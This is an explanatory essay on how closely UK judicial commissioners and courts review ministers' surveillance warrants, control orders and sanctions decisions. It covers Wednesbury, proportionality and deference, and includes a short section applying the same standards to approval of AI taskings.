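# How closely judges and other independent approvers should review state surveillance and AI decisions

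## What an approver can be asked to decide

Some government actions need the consent of someone outside the government before they can start, and surveillance is the usual example. In Britain, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who decides that an agency may intercept someone's calls and messages must normally get a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, to approve the decision first. Canada, the United States, the Netherlands and New Zealand also have approvers. These arrangements differ in who the approver is and what the approver has to decide. Lawyers call the latter the standard of review, and it sets how wrong the original decision must be before the approver can refuse it.

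In a case adapted from the British government's *Interception of communications code of practice* (2025), intelligence suggests that a company in the UK is exporting in breach of sanctions, but the agency does not know which employees are involved. It asks for a six-month warrant to intercept communications across the company's whole network, which would include the messages of many innocent people. The minister finds this proportionate because the suspected crime is serious and there are no names to narrow the warrant to. A judge who reads the same file thinks the agency could probably find the exporters by starting with a warrant for secondary data only (roughly, who contacted whom and when, without the meaning of the messages). The judge accepts that a sensible person could doubt this, but would narrowly refuse the broader warrant if the decision were the judge's alone.

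A judge may accept that a reasonable minister could have granted an interception warrant, even though the judge would have refused it. The agency can then go ahead if the judge only has to decide whether the minister's decision was reasonable, but not if the judge has to decide whether they would have granted the warrant themselves.

### Judicial review and the Wednesbury test

Judicial review is a court's check that a public decision was lawful. Traditionally the court does not retake the decision. Lord Diplock sorted the grounds for intervening into three in the GCHQ case of the 1980s, in words that Christopher Forsyth, a Cambridge professor of public law, called canonical when he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2015:

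- Illegality: a minister authorises interception to settle a quarrel inside the governing party, which is not a purpose the law allows.
- Procedural impropriety: a council takes away a trader's licence without hearing the trader first.
- Irrationality: an education authority dismisses a teacher for having red hair.

Unless one of these grounds is present, Forsyth explained, the decision-maker is free to choose among a range of outcomes and is accountable to Parliament for the choice. He also thought the grounds fit surveillance awkwardly, because nobody can give the target of an interception a hearing beforehand. Part of the procedural ground therefore doesn't apply, and judges may examine the other two more closely to compensate.

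Irrationality is more often called Wednesbury unreasonableness, after a 1940s case against Wednesbury Corporation. A decision fails the test only if no reasonable decision-maker could have made it, so the sanctions warrant passes easily. Lord Diplock said that a decision fails only if it is so "outrageous in its defiance of logic" or morality that nobody sensible who had thought about the question would have made it.

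Lord Justice Singh (2026), in *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, revisited three complaints that Jeffrey Jowell and Anthony Lester made about the test in 1987. They thought it let judges avoid explaining why a decision was unreasonable, applied only to officials who had taken leave of their senses, and was circular. In the 1990s the Court of Appeal adjusted the test to require more justification for decisions that interfered more with human rights. Even with this change, the court upheld a ban on gay people serving in the armed forces in the *Smith* case. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the ban violated the right to private life, and that the English threshold was so high that it effectively kept the domestic courts from considering whether the ban was proportionate.

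Singh finds it hard to believe that an English court would decide *Smith* the same way today, even on purely domestic principles. Reasonableness has become a flexible standard and, depending on the context, may be as powerful as proportionality. The Supreme Court has nevertheless declined to replace reasonableness with proportionality, saying that a change of that size would need a panel of nine justices. The term "judicial review" alone therefore does not specify how closely an approver should examine a decision.

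### Proportionality and deference

Where human rights are at stake British judges use a more structured test, which spread through the law after the Human Rights Act 1998. Interception always engages the right to private life, and the state may interfere with that right only if the measure is necessary for a lawful aim and intrudes no more than the aim justifies. Judges divide the inquiry into four questions, which Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) quotes from a recent sanctions case. For the exporting company they come out like this:

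1. Is the aim important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right? Stopping illegal exports probably is. Finding out who has been rude about the minister is not.
2. Is there a rational connection between the means and the aim? There is if the exporters arrange their deals over the company network, and none if they only ever meet in person.
3. Would a less intrusive measure do, without compromising the aim? This is the judge's worry about secondary data.
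4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community? Even if nothing milder would work, six months of everyone's messages may be too high a price for catching one small shipment.

Proportionality review differs from *Wednesbury* review mainly in that a minister can consider everything relevant, reach a rational conclusion and still lose because the measure does not strike a fair balance. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a court must decide for itself whether a measure breaches human rights, not only check how the minister reached the decision.

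The court may still give the minister's judgment some weight, which lawyers call deference. Forsyth gives two grounds for it: the department and the agencies have more expertise in the field than a judge, and the minister is accountable to Parliament. According to the Supreme Court, the appropriate weight depends on the importance of the right, the degree of interference and how well placed the judges are to assess the matter.

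That weight can greatly affect the outcome of a case. Eugene Shvidler is a British citizen whose assets the Foreign Secretary froze worldwide a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Four justices made their own assessment of proportionality but allowed ministers a wide margin in judging how to put pressure on Russia. They considered it enough that the freeze might plausibly contribute to that pressure, for instance by signalling to others in Shvidler's position that closeness to the Russian elite has consequences, and they upheld it. Lord Leggatt agreed that the aim was important enough, but found that the government had not shown a rational connection between the freeze and that aim, so he did not need to decide whether the freeze struck a fair balance. He still discussed deference. He accepted that the executive knows more about foreign policy, but rejected the idea that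 it is better than a court at judging whether it has itself struck a fair balance, and wrote that judges who defer on that point abdicate their responsibility.

These two positions are in the middle of the range of standards. Under proportionality review with deference, the judge answers the four questions but gives the minister's answers heavy weight. Under proportionality review in which judges form their own view, they may rely on the agency's expertise about the facts, but they give no weight to the minister's belief that the balance is fair. The line between the two is blurred. Public Law for Everyone defends the majority against Lord Leggatt, arguing that they did reach their own conclusion, but criticises their phrase "margin of appreciation" for suggesting that there is an area judges may not review. This is fair to what the majority wrote, but a judge who gives the minister heavy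 weight on all four questions will rarely have much basis for refusing.

Deference to the government also influenced judges in earlier cases. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), five justices found an order cutting an Iranian bank off from the British financial sector disproportionate, because the Treasury had singled the bank out arbitrarily when comparable banks posed the same risk. Four found the order proportionate, partly because the Treasury had a wide margin of judgment and partly because they thought it had good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks alone.

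In June 2026, five judges of Britain's Court of Appeal restored the Home Secretary's ban on the protest group Palestine Action, less than four months after a lower court had ruled against it. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026), the appeal judges held that the lower court had gone wrong on both the Home Secretary's own policy and fair balance. The blog b2fxxx (2026), which is hostile to the ruling, quotes them as accepting that the decision "may have been borderline". Deference matters most in borderline decisions, because it makes no difference to a ban or a warrant that any judge would uphold.

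Suppose the department in the sanctions case says that secondary data would be too slow. A deferential judge will probably accept this and approve. A judge who forms an independent view can accept the department's estimate of the delay and still refuse, having decided that a few weeks' wait is tolerable when the alternative is reading everybody's messages.

### Merits review

In merits review, the approver decides the matter afresh and refuses any action they would not have authorised themselves, even if it is lawful and proportionate. The Supreme Court does not do this, even when it assesses proportionality for itself. The public authority chooses what to do, and the court decides only whether that choice was lawful.

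In Forsyth's example, a minister deciding whether to intercept a foreign diplomat's communications may have to weigh the usefulness of the intelligence against the damage to relations with the diplomat's country. Forsyth thinks a judicial commissioner should not weigh these things. Under merits review the commissioner would have to, and could refuse a proportionate warrant because they thought it was bad diplomacy. Forsyth also asks why anyone would need both a minister and a judge if their roles were the same. This objection seems weaker than his doubt about judges taking on foreign policy, because two people who answer the same question separately can catch mistakes that one of them would miss. Firms ask for two signatures on a large cheque for this reason.

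An appeal court faces a similar choice when it reviews another judge's decision. It can check whether the judge applied the right test and reached a reasonable result, or it can assess proportionality afresh. In *Shvidler* the Supreme Court treated the lighter check as the normal starting point and kept the fresh assessment for cases with special features, such as a new legal regime or an issue of great importance to society. Once the higher courts have settled the principle, appeal courts can return to the lighter check in later cases.

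### How the double lock works

Under Britain's "double lock", a minister decides to issue a warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve the decision. Only certain bodies can apply for an interception warrant, among them the intelligence agencies, the National Crime Agency and the tax authority. More than one official within the agency should scrutinise the application before it goes to the minister. Under the code of practice, the agency must also present its case in a fair and balanced way and make all reasonable efforts to take account of information that weakens it. The approver depends heavily on this because nobody is there to argue for the company.

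The application then goes to the Secretary of State, or to the Scottish Ministers in some serious crime cases. The minister must judge that the warrant is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for the country's economic well-being so far as that bears on national security. The minister must also judge that the interception is proportionate, consider whether the agency could reasonably get the information by less intrusive means, and be satisfied with the safeguards for handling the material collected. A senior official can sign for an absent minister, but the minister must still personally authorise the warrant.

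The agency still cannot act. A judicial commissioner receives the same application and reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality. If the commissioner wants clarification, the agency and the department must provide it. The request should go through the department so that officials can work out whether the minister also needs to consider the new information. Once the commissioner approves, the minister can issue the warrant, which lasts six months. A commissioner must also approve any renewal.

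A commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then drop the warrant or ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners' office (IPCO), to decide whether to approve it. If the Investigatory Powers Commissioner also refuses, or made the original refusal, there is no further appeal under the Act.

In urgent cases, such as an imminent threat to life or a drugs shipment about to land, the minister can issue the warrant first, and a commissioner must review it within three working days. Under section 24, in the Act's part on *Lawful interception of communications*, a refusal at that stage ends the warrant, and the minister cannot take the matter to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The agency must then stop the interception as soon as practicable, though it may already have obtained the information it wanted.

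Section 23(2) of the Act sets the commissioner's standard of review, which has two limbs. Under the judicial-review limb, the commissioner must apply "the same principles as would be applied by a court" hearing a judicial review. Under the privacy limb, which was not in the draft bill of 2015, the commissioner must consider necessity and proportionality "with a sufficient degree of care as to ensure" compliance with the Act's general privacy duties. One of those duties, recorded in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Overview of Relevant Legislation*, requires the commissioner as well as the minister to have regard to whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same end.

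The limbs may lead to different decisions. Under the judicial-review limb, the commissioner in the sanctions case might ask whether the minister's view of secondary data is defensible, give it some weight, and approve. Approval is harder under the privacy limb, because a commissioner who has personally considered the less intrusive option and thinks it would work will struggle to call the wider warrant necessary. "Care" could also be read more narrowly, as describing how closely to read the file without changing the question to be decided. The privacy duties are only duties to have regard, and the Act lists national security and the prevention of serious crime among the considerations that can compete with them. The judicial-review limb doesn't set a fixed standard either, because judges' own principles are so flexible. The commissioners published their reading in IPCO's *Advisory Notice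 on the Approval of Warrants, Authorisations and Notices* (2018), which Computer Weekly reported went further than many commentators had expected.

### The same choice for AI tasking

An AI tasking is an official instruction that sets an AI system to work for a state purpose and specifies its targets, data, permissions and limits. In the sanctions case, it could be an order for a system to read all the intercepted messages, pick out the employees who look involved and start building files on them. Commissioners already consider a small part of this. Under the code of practice, applicants must consider measures, such as automated systems, to reduce the intrusion on bystanders, and should specify them where possible so that the minister and commissioner can take them into account. If the law required independent approval of the tasking itself, someone would have to decide which question from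 the same range the approver should answer. The official might believe that bystanders lose little privacy when only software reads their messages. Under Wednesbury, the approver would have to accept that view because a reasonable official could hold it. An approver who had to judge proportionality independently could disagree and refuse, and one with full merits review could refuse even a proportionate tasking, for instance because the system makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

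## Control orders and security cases: how far the same legal phrase can stretch

The judicial-review part of the Investigatory Powers Act reused a formula from the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, which told judges to apply "the principles applicable on an application for judicial review" when they checked the Home Secretary's restrictions on terrorism suspects. Those words left judges a lot of room. They decided some questions for themselves, while in other national security cases judges applying the same principles left most of the decision to the minister. MPs and their witnesses later drew on both groups of cases when they argued about surveillance warrants.

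### The two stages of a control order

A control order let the government restrict the daily life of someone it suspected of terrorism, without a conviction. The Home Secretary needed reasonable grounds for suspecting that the person was or had been involved in terrorism-related activity, and had to consider the order necessary to protect the public. An order lasted twelve months and could be renewed. The restrictions could be severe. The Court of Appeal's *AM v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) describes a man who had to move out of the family home, wear a tag, keep an eight-hour curfew and let the police search his residence at any time. He could not meet anyone outside his residence without first arranging it with the Home Secretary.

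The Home Secretary needed a judge's permission before making an order, except in urgent cases. The judge had to consider whether the decision was "obviously flawed" and could do this without hearing from the suspect, who might not know about the application.

If the judge gave permission, a full hearing had to follow as soon as reasonably practicable. The judge then asked whether the Home Secretary's decisions were "flawed", no longer "obviously" flawed. This test applied to the conditions for making the order and to each restriction in it. A judge who found a flaw could quash the order, quash individual restrictions, or direct the Home Secretary to revoke or change the order. If the judge found no flaw, the order had to continue. Judicial-review principles governed both stages, so a single section of the Act used the same phrase for a quick check and a full hearing.

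Parliament allowed only a court to make control orders so severe that they breached the right to liberty in Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government first had to opt out of that article. The government had not done so when the leading case on control orders came up in 2006.

The Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 replaced control orders with notices (TPIMs) but kept the two stages of court review. A judge still refuses permission only if the Home Secretary's decision is obviously flawed. At the later review hearing, the judge applies judicial-review principles in deciding whether the conditions for the notice were met and are still met. The requirement that they still be met comes from a Court of Appeal decision on the older Act.

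### What the Court of Appeal decided in MB

Mr Justice Sullivan, the first judge to consider the case of a suspect known as MB, held in April 2006 that judicial oversight of control orders was so limited in practice as to be an affront to justice (*Secretary of State for the Home Department v MB*, High Court). He could not see how a judge could realistically ever find the Home Secretary's decision flawed on the one-sided information available when it was taken. He declared the procedure incompatible with the right to a fair hearing, but he had to leave MB's order in place because such a declaration does not stop an Act of Parliament from applying.

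Four months later the Court of Appeal reversed him in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v MB* (2006), reading the same words as requiring a much wider review. The judges noted that everyone in the High Court had, "astonishingly", overlooked a provision of the 2005 Act that made the control-order court the proper place to bring human-rights complaints about an order. They also held that a judge must ask whether the Home Secretary's decisions are flawed at the time of the hearing, so evidence that emerges after the order is made also counts.

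The court then separated the two conditions for an order. It held that whether there are reasonable grounds for suspicion is "an objective question of fact". The Act required reasonable grounds to exist, not just that the Home Secretary think they did, so a judge had to look at what the suspect was alleged to have done and decide whether it amounted to reasonable grounds. Keir Starmer, then MB's barrister and later prime minister, had argued for a demanding standard, and the judges agreed with him on this point.

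Suppose the Security Service says that a man has been sending coded messages to a bomb-maker. If the judge concludes from the evidence that the messages were about a second-hand car, they are no longer a ground for suspicion, even if the Home Secretary sincerely believed they were. But the judge doesn't have to decide whether the man is a terrorist. The control order can stand if there are reasonable grounds for suspecting him, even if he is innocent.

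The test for necessity was different, because the Act asked what the Home Secretary "considers" necessary. The court accepted that the Home Secretary is better placed than a judge to decide which measures will protect the public, and that judges therefore owe the decision "a degree of deference". But it told judges to give "intense scrutiny" to the need for each restriction. It compared the task to setting bail conditions, and said that when a restriction is particularly onerous, the judge should explore other ways to achieve the same result. For instance, if the worry is that a suspect will fly abroad to fight, a judge might ask why a curfew is needed if his passport is taken away.

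In practice, judges came close to making the original decision afresh. In a 2007 case about a man known as AL, a High Court judge who followed *MB* said the issues were whether there were reasonable grounds for suspicion and whether the order and all its restrictions were necessary. That wording does not limit the judge to asking whether the Home Secretary's answers were rational.

AM's case shows how thorough a full hearing could be. The Security Service believed he was "Izzy", a man in the north of England waiting for instructions in a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. AM submitted nine witness statements and gave evidence in person. A Security Service witness also gave evidence. AM's lawyers could challenge it, and so could a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who acts for the suspect in the secret part of the hearing. The judge wrote three judgments, only one of them fully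 public. He reached his own conclusion that AM had lied systematically and posed a very high risk. On the restrictions, however, he said that the Home Secretary "was entitled to impose" them, the more deferential language that *MB* allows on necessity.

### Why judges defer on national security

The leading case for deferential review, the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman (AP)* (2001), predates control orders. The Home Secretary wanted to deport a Pakistani minister of religion working in Oldham because, according to the Law Gazette, he was associated with an organisation involved in terrorism on the Indian subcontinent. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal that hears immigration and citizenship cases involving national security, allowed his appeal because it required the allegations to be proved to a high degree of probability.

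The Law Lords held that this was the wrong question. Lord Hoffmann explained that the Home Secretary was predicting danger, and that nobody can do this by asking whether each allegation, taken alone, has been proved. The UK Supreme Court has since illustrated this with an example from a child-protection case. In 1940, air-raid wardens receive five unconfirmed sightings of possible enemy bombers. They cannot say that any one sighting was probably a bomber, but they would be foolish not to sound the alarm. Lord Hoffmann added that even a tribunal that prefers a different view of the danger should not ordinarily interfere with one that the Home Secretary could reasonably hold, which brings *Rehman* close to *Wednesbury* on that question.

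The UK Supreme Court's *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) gives the fullest recent account of the two usual reasons for deference, expertise and accountability. Judges lack what serving intelligence officers know, such as an informant's track record and motives, or how likely a target is to have noticed a listening device. Even the former intelligence officials who sit on SIAC are out of touch with current sources. On accountability, the court relied on Lord Hoffmann's postscript to *Rehman*, added after the attacks of 11 September 2001, where he said that decisions with such serious results for the community need democratic legitimacy.

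Expertise is a good reason to defer to a minister's estimate of how dangerous someone is, while accountability is more a reason to defer on how much danger the country should accept. Neither gives a minister much insight into how a restriction or intrusion affects the person subjected to it. In *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), the Palestine Action case, the Court of Appeal accepted that the Home Secretary has no special claim to judge how a measure affects individuals.

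In *Beghal* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld a power to stop and question travellers at ports without suspecting them of anything. According to Just Security, a legal website, two of the justices described a "tension" in the judges' role. It calls for "vigilance", to make sure that officials use such powers only where necessary and proportionate, and "circumspection", because the executive knows more about risks to national security. The barrister Lord Pannick concluded from the case that judges would leave ministers a margin even if the legislation did not mention judicial review. Four years later, the European Court of Human Rights found that the power, as it stood when police stopped Sylvie Beghal, lacked adequate safeguards and breached her right to private life.

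*Begum v SIAC* (2021) involved both approaches in one appeal. Shamima Begum had left London as a schoolgirl for territory held by Islamic State, and the Home Secretary took away her citizenship. Lord Reed said SIAC should ask whether the Home Secretary had acted as no reasonable minister could, or had made findings without evidence. But when SIAC considers whether the decision complies with human rights, it "has to make its own independent assessment".

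In *U3*, the Supreme Court showed how little that independence can change. The appellant had lived in ISIL territory with her three children for about three years. The Home Secretary assessed that she was aligned with ISIL and removed her British citizenship. He later refused to let her back into the country, although her children were by then living with relatives in Britain. She wanted SIAC to decide the disputed facts for itself. The justices held that the central question was whether the evidence as a whole gave the Home Secretary's assessment a rational basis. An assessment could meet that test even if some fact behind it was less than 50% likely.

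On the children's right to family life, by contrast, SIAC had to decide for itself how the refusal affected them, what was in their best interests and whether the interference was proportionate, and it did. But once the Home Secretary's view of the risk stood, the mother's own lawyer conceded that she was unlikely to win. A judge can weigh all the interests independently and still have little influence on the result if the minister supplies the estimate of danger.

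### Proportionality in Miss Behavin' and Shvidler

The rule that courts decide human-rights questions for themselves owes much to a 2007 House of Lords decision about a sex shop licence. Belfast City Council had refused the licence to Miss Behavin' Ltd, and Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal quashed the refusal because the council had not properly considered the company's rights to free expression and property. The House of Lords restored the refusal. It held that the court had to decide for itself whether the refusal actually breached those rights, rather than judge how well the councillors had reasoned, and it found no breach.

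The principle can therefore help the government as well as its opponents, because a minister who never thought about proportionality can win if the measure is in fact proportionate. Careful reasoning still matters, because judges have little reason to defer to a minister who never considered the question.

The sanctions legislation of 2018 also requires a court to apply the principles of judicial review. In *Shvidler*, the UK Supreme Court noted this requirement at the start of its judgment, and all five justices still assessed proportionality for themselves. It is therefore hard to argue that the phrase limits a judge to *Wednesbury* review when human rights are at stake.

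The UK Supreme Court majority gave ministers a wide margin on all four proportionality questions, though on fair balance the margin covered only the weight of the public interest. It reasoned that a less direct link between a measure and its aim may be enough when the public interest is very important, and that sanctions often have to be severe and open-ended to work. It thought Shvidler's family could meet its core needs through government licences, even if private schooling and luxuries suffered. In a companion case about a yacht detained in London, where the owner said he was losing charter income, all five justices sided with the government. The money would very likely have been spent in Russia otherwise, so the link to the aim was easier to see.

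Lord Leggatt, dissenting in Shvidler's case, thought that the government's case for a rational connection lacked credibility and that courts fail in their duty if they "simply rubber-stamp" such assertions. Public Law for Everyone sets out his reasons for refusing to defer on fair balance: judges are independent, have a special responsibility for individual liberty, and are used to testing arguments against demanding standards of public reason, whereas the executive naturally leans towards the collective interest. He disliked the term "fair balance" because it suggests that a wrong to a person and a benefit to society can be measured on the same scale, and he preferred to ask whether the interference was just.

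Public Law for Everyone argues that this change of wording would probably make little practical difference. The point about independence is harder to dismiss, because a department that has chosen a measure and wants to keep it is badly placed to judge whether the measure is fair to the person it burdens.

For now the majority's approach is the law, and the Court of Appeal applied it in *Ammori*. The lower court had said that judges must allow the Home Secretary "some latitude" over the ban on Palestine Action. The Court of Appeal held that this materially understated the deference required. Amnesty and Liberty argued that the Home Secretary deserved less deference because Parliament had barely scrutinised the ban. The judges rejected this because they were deferring to the executive, to which Parliament had delegated the power. That answer is slightly awkward if accountability to Parliament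 is one of the main reasons for deferring.

The judges did consider civil claims, asset freezes and ordinary prosecutions as alternatives, but found that none would achieve the same result, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Appeal upholds Palestine Action proscription* (2026). Freezing assets would not break up the network, and prosecuting people after an attack leaves the organisation free to plan another. The UK Supreme Court (2026) has since taken up the case, but only on whether the ban is compatible with the rights to free expression and assembly. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports that the court heard argument in November and reserved its decision. Lord Reed and Lord Sales, both in the *Shvidler* majority, are on the panel.

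### How well the comparison with surveillance holds

Lawyers who wanted strong judicial control of surveillance liked *MB* because it showed judges deciding for themselves under a judicial-review test. Byron Karemba (2016) argued in *The Investigatory Powers Bill* that they relied on it too heavily, because loss of liberty is a special case. Article 5 permits detention only on a short list of grounds, whereas Article 8, which protects private life, allows any interference that is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Judges may therefore look less closely at a warrant than at a control order.

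The legal half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because MB's case was not about Article 5, the right to liberty. The Home Secretary could make only orders that did not breach that right, and the Court of Appeal recorded that nobody suggested MB's order breached it. Karemba's point about severity is stronger. Someone under a control order like AM's feels it all day, while someone whose messages the state intercepts may never notice. But AM's order targeted one suspect, and the warrant against the sanctions-busting company would expose every innocent person on its network.

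A bigger difficulty is that the Acts are worded differently. The Court of Appeal held that judges should decide the question of suspicion themselves because the 2005 Act required reasonable grounds to exist. For an interception warrant, the minister has to "consider" that it is necessary and proportionate, and the Investigatory Powers Act has no separate test of reasonable suspicion. So the part of *MB* that carries over is its approach to necessity, which combines deference with intense scrutiny. A commissioner who followed this approach in the company case would press the department on why it could not start with secondary data, but would give its answer some weight.

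*Miss Behavin'* and *Shvidler* are better authorities for a commissioner who wants to go further. Both concerned rights that, like privacy, the state may restrict proportionately, and neither depends on how the statute describes the minister's state of mind. But *Shvidler* also gives ministers wide latitude on national security. The company warrant rests on a sanctions investigation, so a commissioner would first have to decide how far that latitude applies when the question is mostly how to catch criminals.

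The procedures differ even more than the rights do. A warrant application looks most like the first stage of a control order, where a judge saw one side's papers and refused only if the decision was obviously flawed. Even so, commissioners should probably review warrants more strictly, because the light check on a control order was tolerable only as a temporary measure until the full hearing. The target of an interception warrant normally gets no such hearing. Parliament also left the words "obviously flawed" out of the Investigatory Powers Act, though it had used them in 2005 and 2011.

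So commissioners have good reason to look harder than the judge did at the permission stage, but they have much less to work with than the judge at the full hearing. Just Security backed Lord Pannick's proposals for special advocates in warrant cases and for anonymised judgments on points of principle. Special advocates would matter most when the outcome depends on a department's claims about its own work. If officials claim that secondary data would take too long to identify the exporters, a special advocate could ask how long it took last time. A commissioner can ask this too, but has to think of the question without help from anyone whose job is to challenge the department.

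## How Parliament wrote the test for surveillance warrants

Most of these doubts came up while Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill in 2015 and 2016. Until then, a minister could authorise interception without asking a judge, and independent commissioners checked a sample of the warrants afterwards. The draft Bill of November 2015 required a judge to approve a warrant before interception could start. That winter, the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill (2016), a group of MPs and peers, heard a long argument about whether the judge should decide on the warrant or only review the minister's decision.

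### The rival designs of 2015

In Britain, former judges serving as commissioners already made some decisions of this kind themselves. Before the police could hide a microphone in a suspect's car, a commissioner had to agree that this was necessary and proportionate. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice who ran that system, told the Joint Committee that a commissioner could refuse the bug as disproportionate if, for example, the suspect's wife also drove the car and nobody suspected her of anything.

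David Anderson, then the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wanted judges to issue interception warrants too. If a warrant served defence or foreign policy, a minister would first certify that it was needed for that purpose, and the judge could depart from the certificate only on judicial-review grounds. According to the Independent Surveillance Review's *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, Anderson thought this would let ministers assess the country's defence and foreign-policy priorities while judges checked that the warrant complied with the law. He also had practical reasons. American service providers disliked having a politician authorise warrants and were more used to a court doing so. About 70% of the roughly 2,300 warrants that the Home Secretary authorised each year were for the police, and in nearly every other country he knew of, the police went to a judge.

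The Independent Surveillance Review, which summarised Anderson's scheme, also proposed its own. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, had convened the review's panel of twelve, which ranged from former security chiefs to civil liberties advocates. The review divided warrants by purpose. A judicial commissioner would authorise warrants aimed at serious and organised crime, and the Home Secretary would only receive a copy. A minister would authorise warrants for national security (which included diplomacy and foreign policy) or economic well-being, and a commissioner would conduct a judicial review before they took effect. The panel thought that judges were best at applying legal tests, but that ministers knew more about threats and could better judge what national security made necessary and proportionate.

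The two schemes could produce different results for the company that breaches sanctions, where the judge would narrowly refuse the warrant. If the agency applies to detect serious crime, the judge's refusal stands under both schemes. But the department might say that enforcing sanctions is foreign policy. Under Anderson's scheme, the judge would then have to respect the minister's certificate about foreign policy, but would probably still decide whether reading everyone's messages was proportionate. Under RUSI's scheme, the minister would make the whole decision and the judge would only review it, so officials would have a reason to present a case as national security whenever they could. Forsyth acknowledged to the Joint Committee that the categories overlap, for instance when a gang launders money to pay for terrorist attacks. He thought such cases should count as national security.

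The Home Office avoided this problem by treating all interception warrants alike. Under clause 19 of the draft Bill, a minister would decide whether to issue the warrant, and a commissioner would review the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, using judicial-review principles. Anderson had wanted that test only for a minister's certificate, and RUSI only for warrants concerning national security or economic well-being. The Home Office applied it to the whole of every interception warrant, including warrants against ordinary drug dealers.

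### Ministers, judges and blame

Some witnesses did not want judges involved in these decisions at all. Lord Carlile, a barrister and peer, told the Joint Committee that ministers answer to Parliament and ultimately to their voters, and that a prime minister can move a bad minister at short notice, while nobody can do this to a judge. The campaign group Big Brother Watch replied that no minister had ever explained a warrant decision to Parliament.

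David Davis, a Conservative MP and former shadow home secretary, developed this reply before the Joint Committee. He pointed out that ministers usually could not talk about a warrant. He also thought that after an attack MPs would ask what had gone wrong and care least about who had signed a warrant. Before the 2005 London bombings, for instance, the authorities had a photograph of Mohammad Sidique Khan, one of the bombers, but cropped it so badly that nobody could recognise him. Davis wanted a trained judge to decide, with plenty of time and the full case, because he thought ministers were making life-changing decisions from a summary.

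Lord Judge took the opposite view on national security. He said that if a bomb went off in London that night, the Home Secretary would have to answer for it to the House of Commons, and no judge would. Both men may be right, because a minister can be accountable for the country's safety in general without having to defend a particular warrant. That accountability is a good reason to let ministers set priorities, but a weaker reason to defer to them about whether an agency needs to read the messages of a whole company.

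Forsyth worried that judges would share the blame for attacks. He imagined a Home Secretary telling an angry House of Commons after an attack that he or she had wanted to watch the killers but a commissioner had refused. He thought this would drag judges into politics. He also thought that the public trusts judges more than ministers or Parliament, and that the double lock could look like an attempt to borrow that trust for interception.

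The risk exists under any system in which a judge can say no, including the one Lord Judge already ran for police surveillance, but its size depends on the standard of review. A judge who refuses a warrant because the agency has no evidence is easier to defend than one who admits the warrant was reasonable but would have struck the balance differently. Judges who expect criticism for refusing may approve doubtful warrants to protect themselves, and nobody is likely to find out.

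### What judicial review would mean for a warrant

Dozens of submissions to the Joint Committee raised concerns about the reference to judicial review. The free-speech organisation Article 19 expected commissioners to apply the *Wednesbury* test, under which they would hardly ever overturn a minister's decision. Others feared that judges would approve warrants without real scrutiny. The barrister Tom Hickman answered that courts already decide for themselves whether a measure is necessary and proportionate in human-rights cases, citing *Miss Behavin'*. He argued that commissioners would surely do the same, because interception always affects privacy.

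According to Just Security, Lord Pannick had reached a similar conclusion in *The Times*, relying mainly on cases about personal liberty, though he expected judges to leave ministers a margin, as in *Beghal*. Anderson told the committee that he agreed with the article and that it was usually foolish to disagree with Pannick about judicial review. Sir Stanley Burnton, a retired judge who oversaw interception at the time, said the committee could forget about *Wednesbury* in this context.

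Martin Chamberlain, another barrister, was less sure. He described judicial review as a spectrum that runs from interfering only with plainly absurd decisions to working through the details and coming close to substituting the judge's own view. In almost every case, Chamberlain said, the parties argue about where on the spectrum it belongs, and the word "proportionality" does not settle the matter because judges can apply that test strictly or leniently. A commissioner would weigh a benefit to national security against a loss of privacy, and judges usually give an elected minister a lot of latitude on that sort of question.

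He suggested that the committee find out what the government wanted by asking it to state in Parliament, in terms that lawyers could later rely on in court, that it meant intensive review. Chamberlain doubted that the government would agree, because it would probably want to remain free to argue for light-touch review before the commissioners.

All five justices in *Shvidler* judged proportionality for themselves, so Hickman was right about the question a judge has to answer. But four of them deferred heavily, which makes Chamberlain's evidence a better guide to how often a judge is likely to refuse approval.

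Matthew Ryder, who gave evidence alongside Chamberlain, was more worried about how the facts would be reviewed. When the police want a search warrant in a terrorism investigation, a judge looks at the evidence, can call for more, and decides whether it is good enough. In a judicial review, Ryder said, the judge is essentially bound by the minister's assessment of the facts. Suppose an informant claims to have heard two of the company's managers discussing illegal shipments, and the minister believes it. A judge deciding on a search warrant could reject the claim as gossip, but a commissioner might have to accept it so long as the minister's view was rational.

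This describes quite well how the Supreme Court treated estimates of danger in *U3*. But Ryder went too far if he meant that judges must accept every finding. After *MB*, judges had to decide about suspicion for themselves, and even in *U3* the tribunal formed its own view of the effect on the children. A commissioner could therefore largely accept what the department says about the exporters, but form an independent view of how many innocent employees would lose their privacy.

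Ryder also pointed out that judicial review normally involves two sides, but nobody would be there to argue against the warrant. For this reason, the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law, a research institute, and others wanted special advocates. The Centre also wanted judges to authorise at least some kinds of warrant without a minister, as did organisations including Liberty, Amnesty and Privacy International.

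The Home Office described its test inconsistently. Paul Lincoln, one of its directors, said commissioners would have to decide whether the action was rational, lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that the minister would apply the same tests. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, said judicial-review principles would give judges flexibility, depending on how much a warrant affected the individual. But she added that judges were "not re-taking the decision" and would only look for flaws in it.

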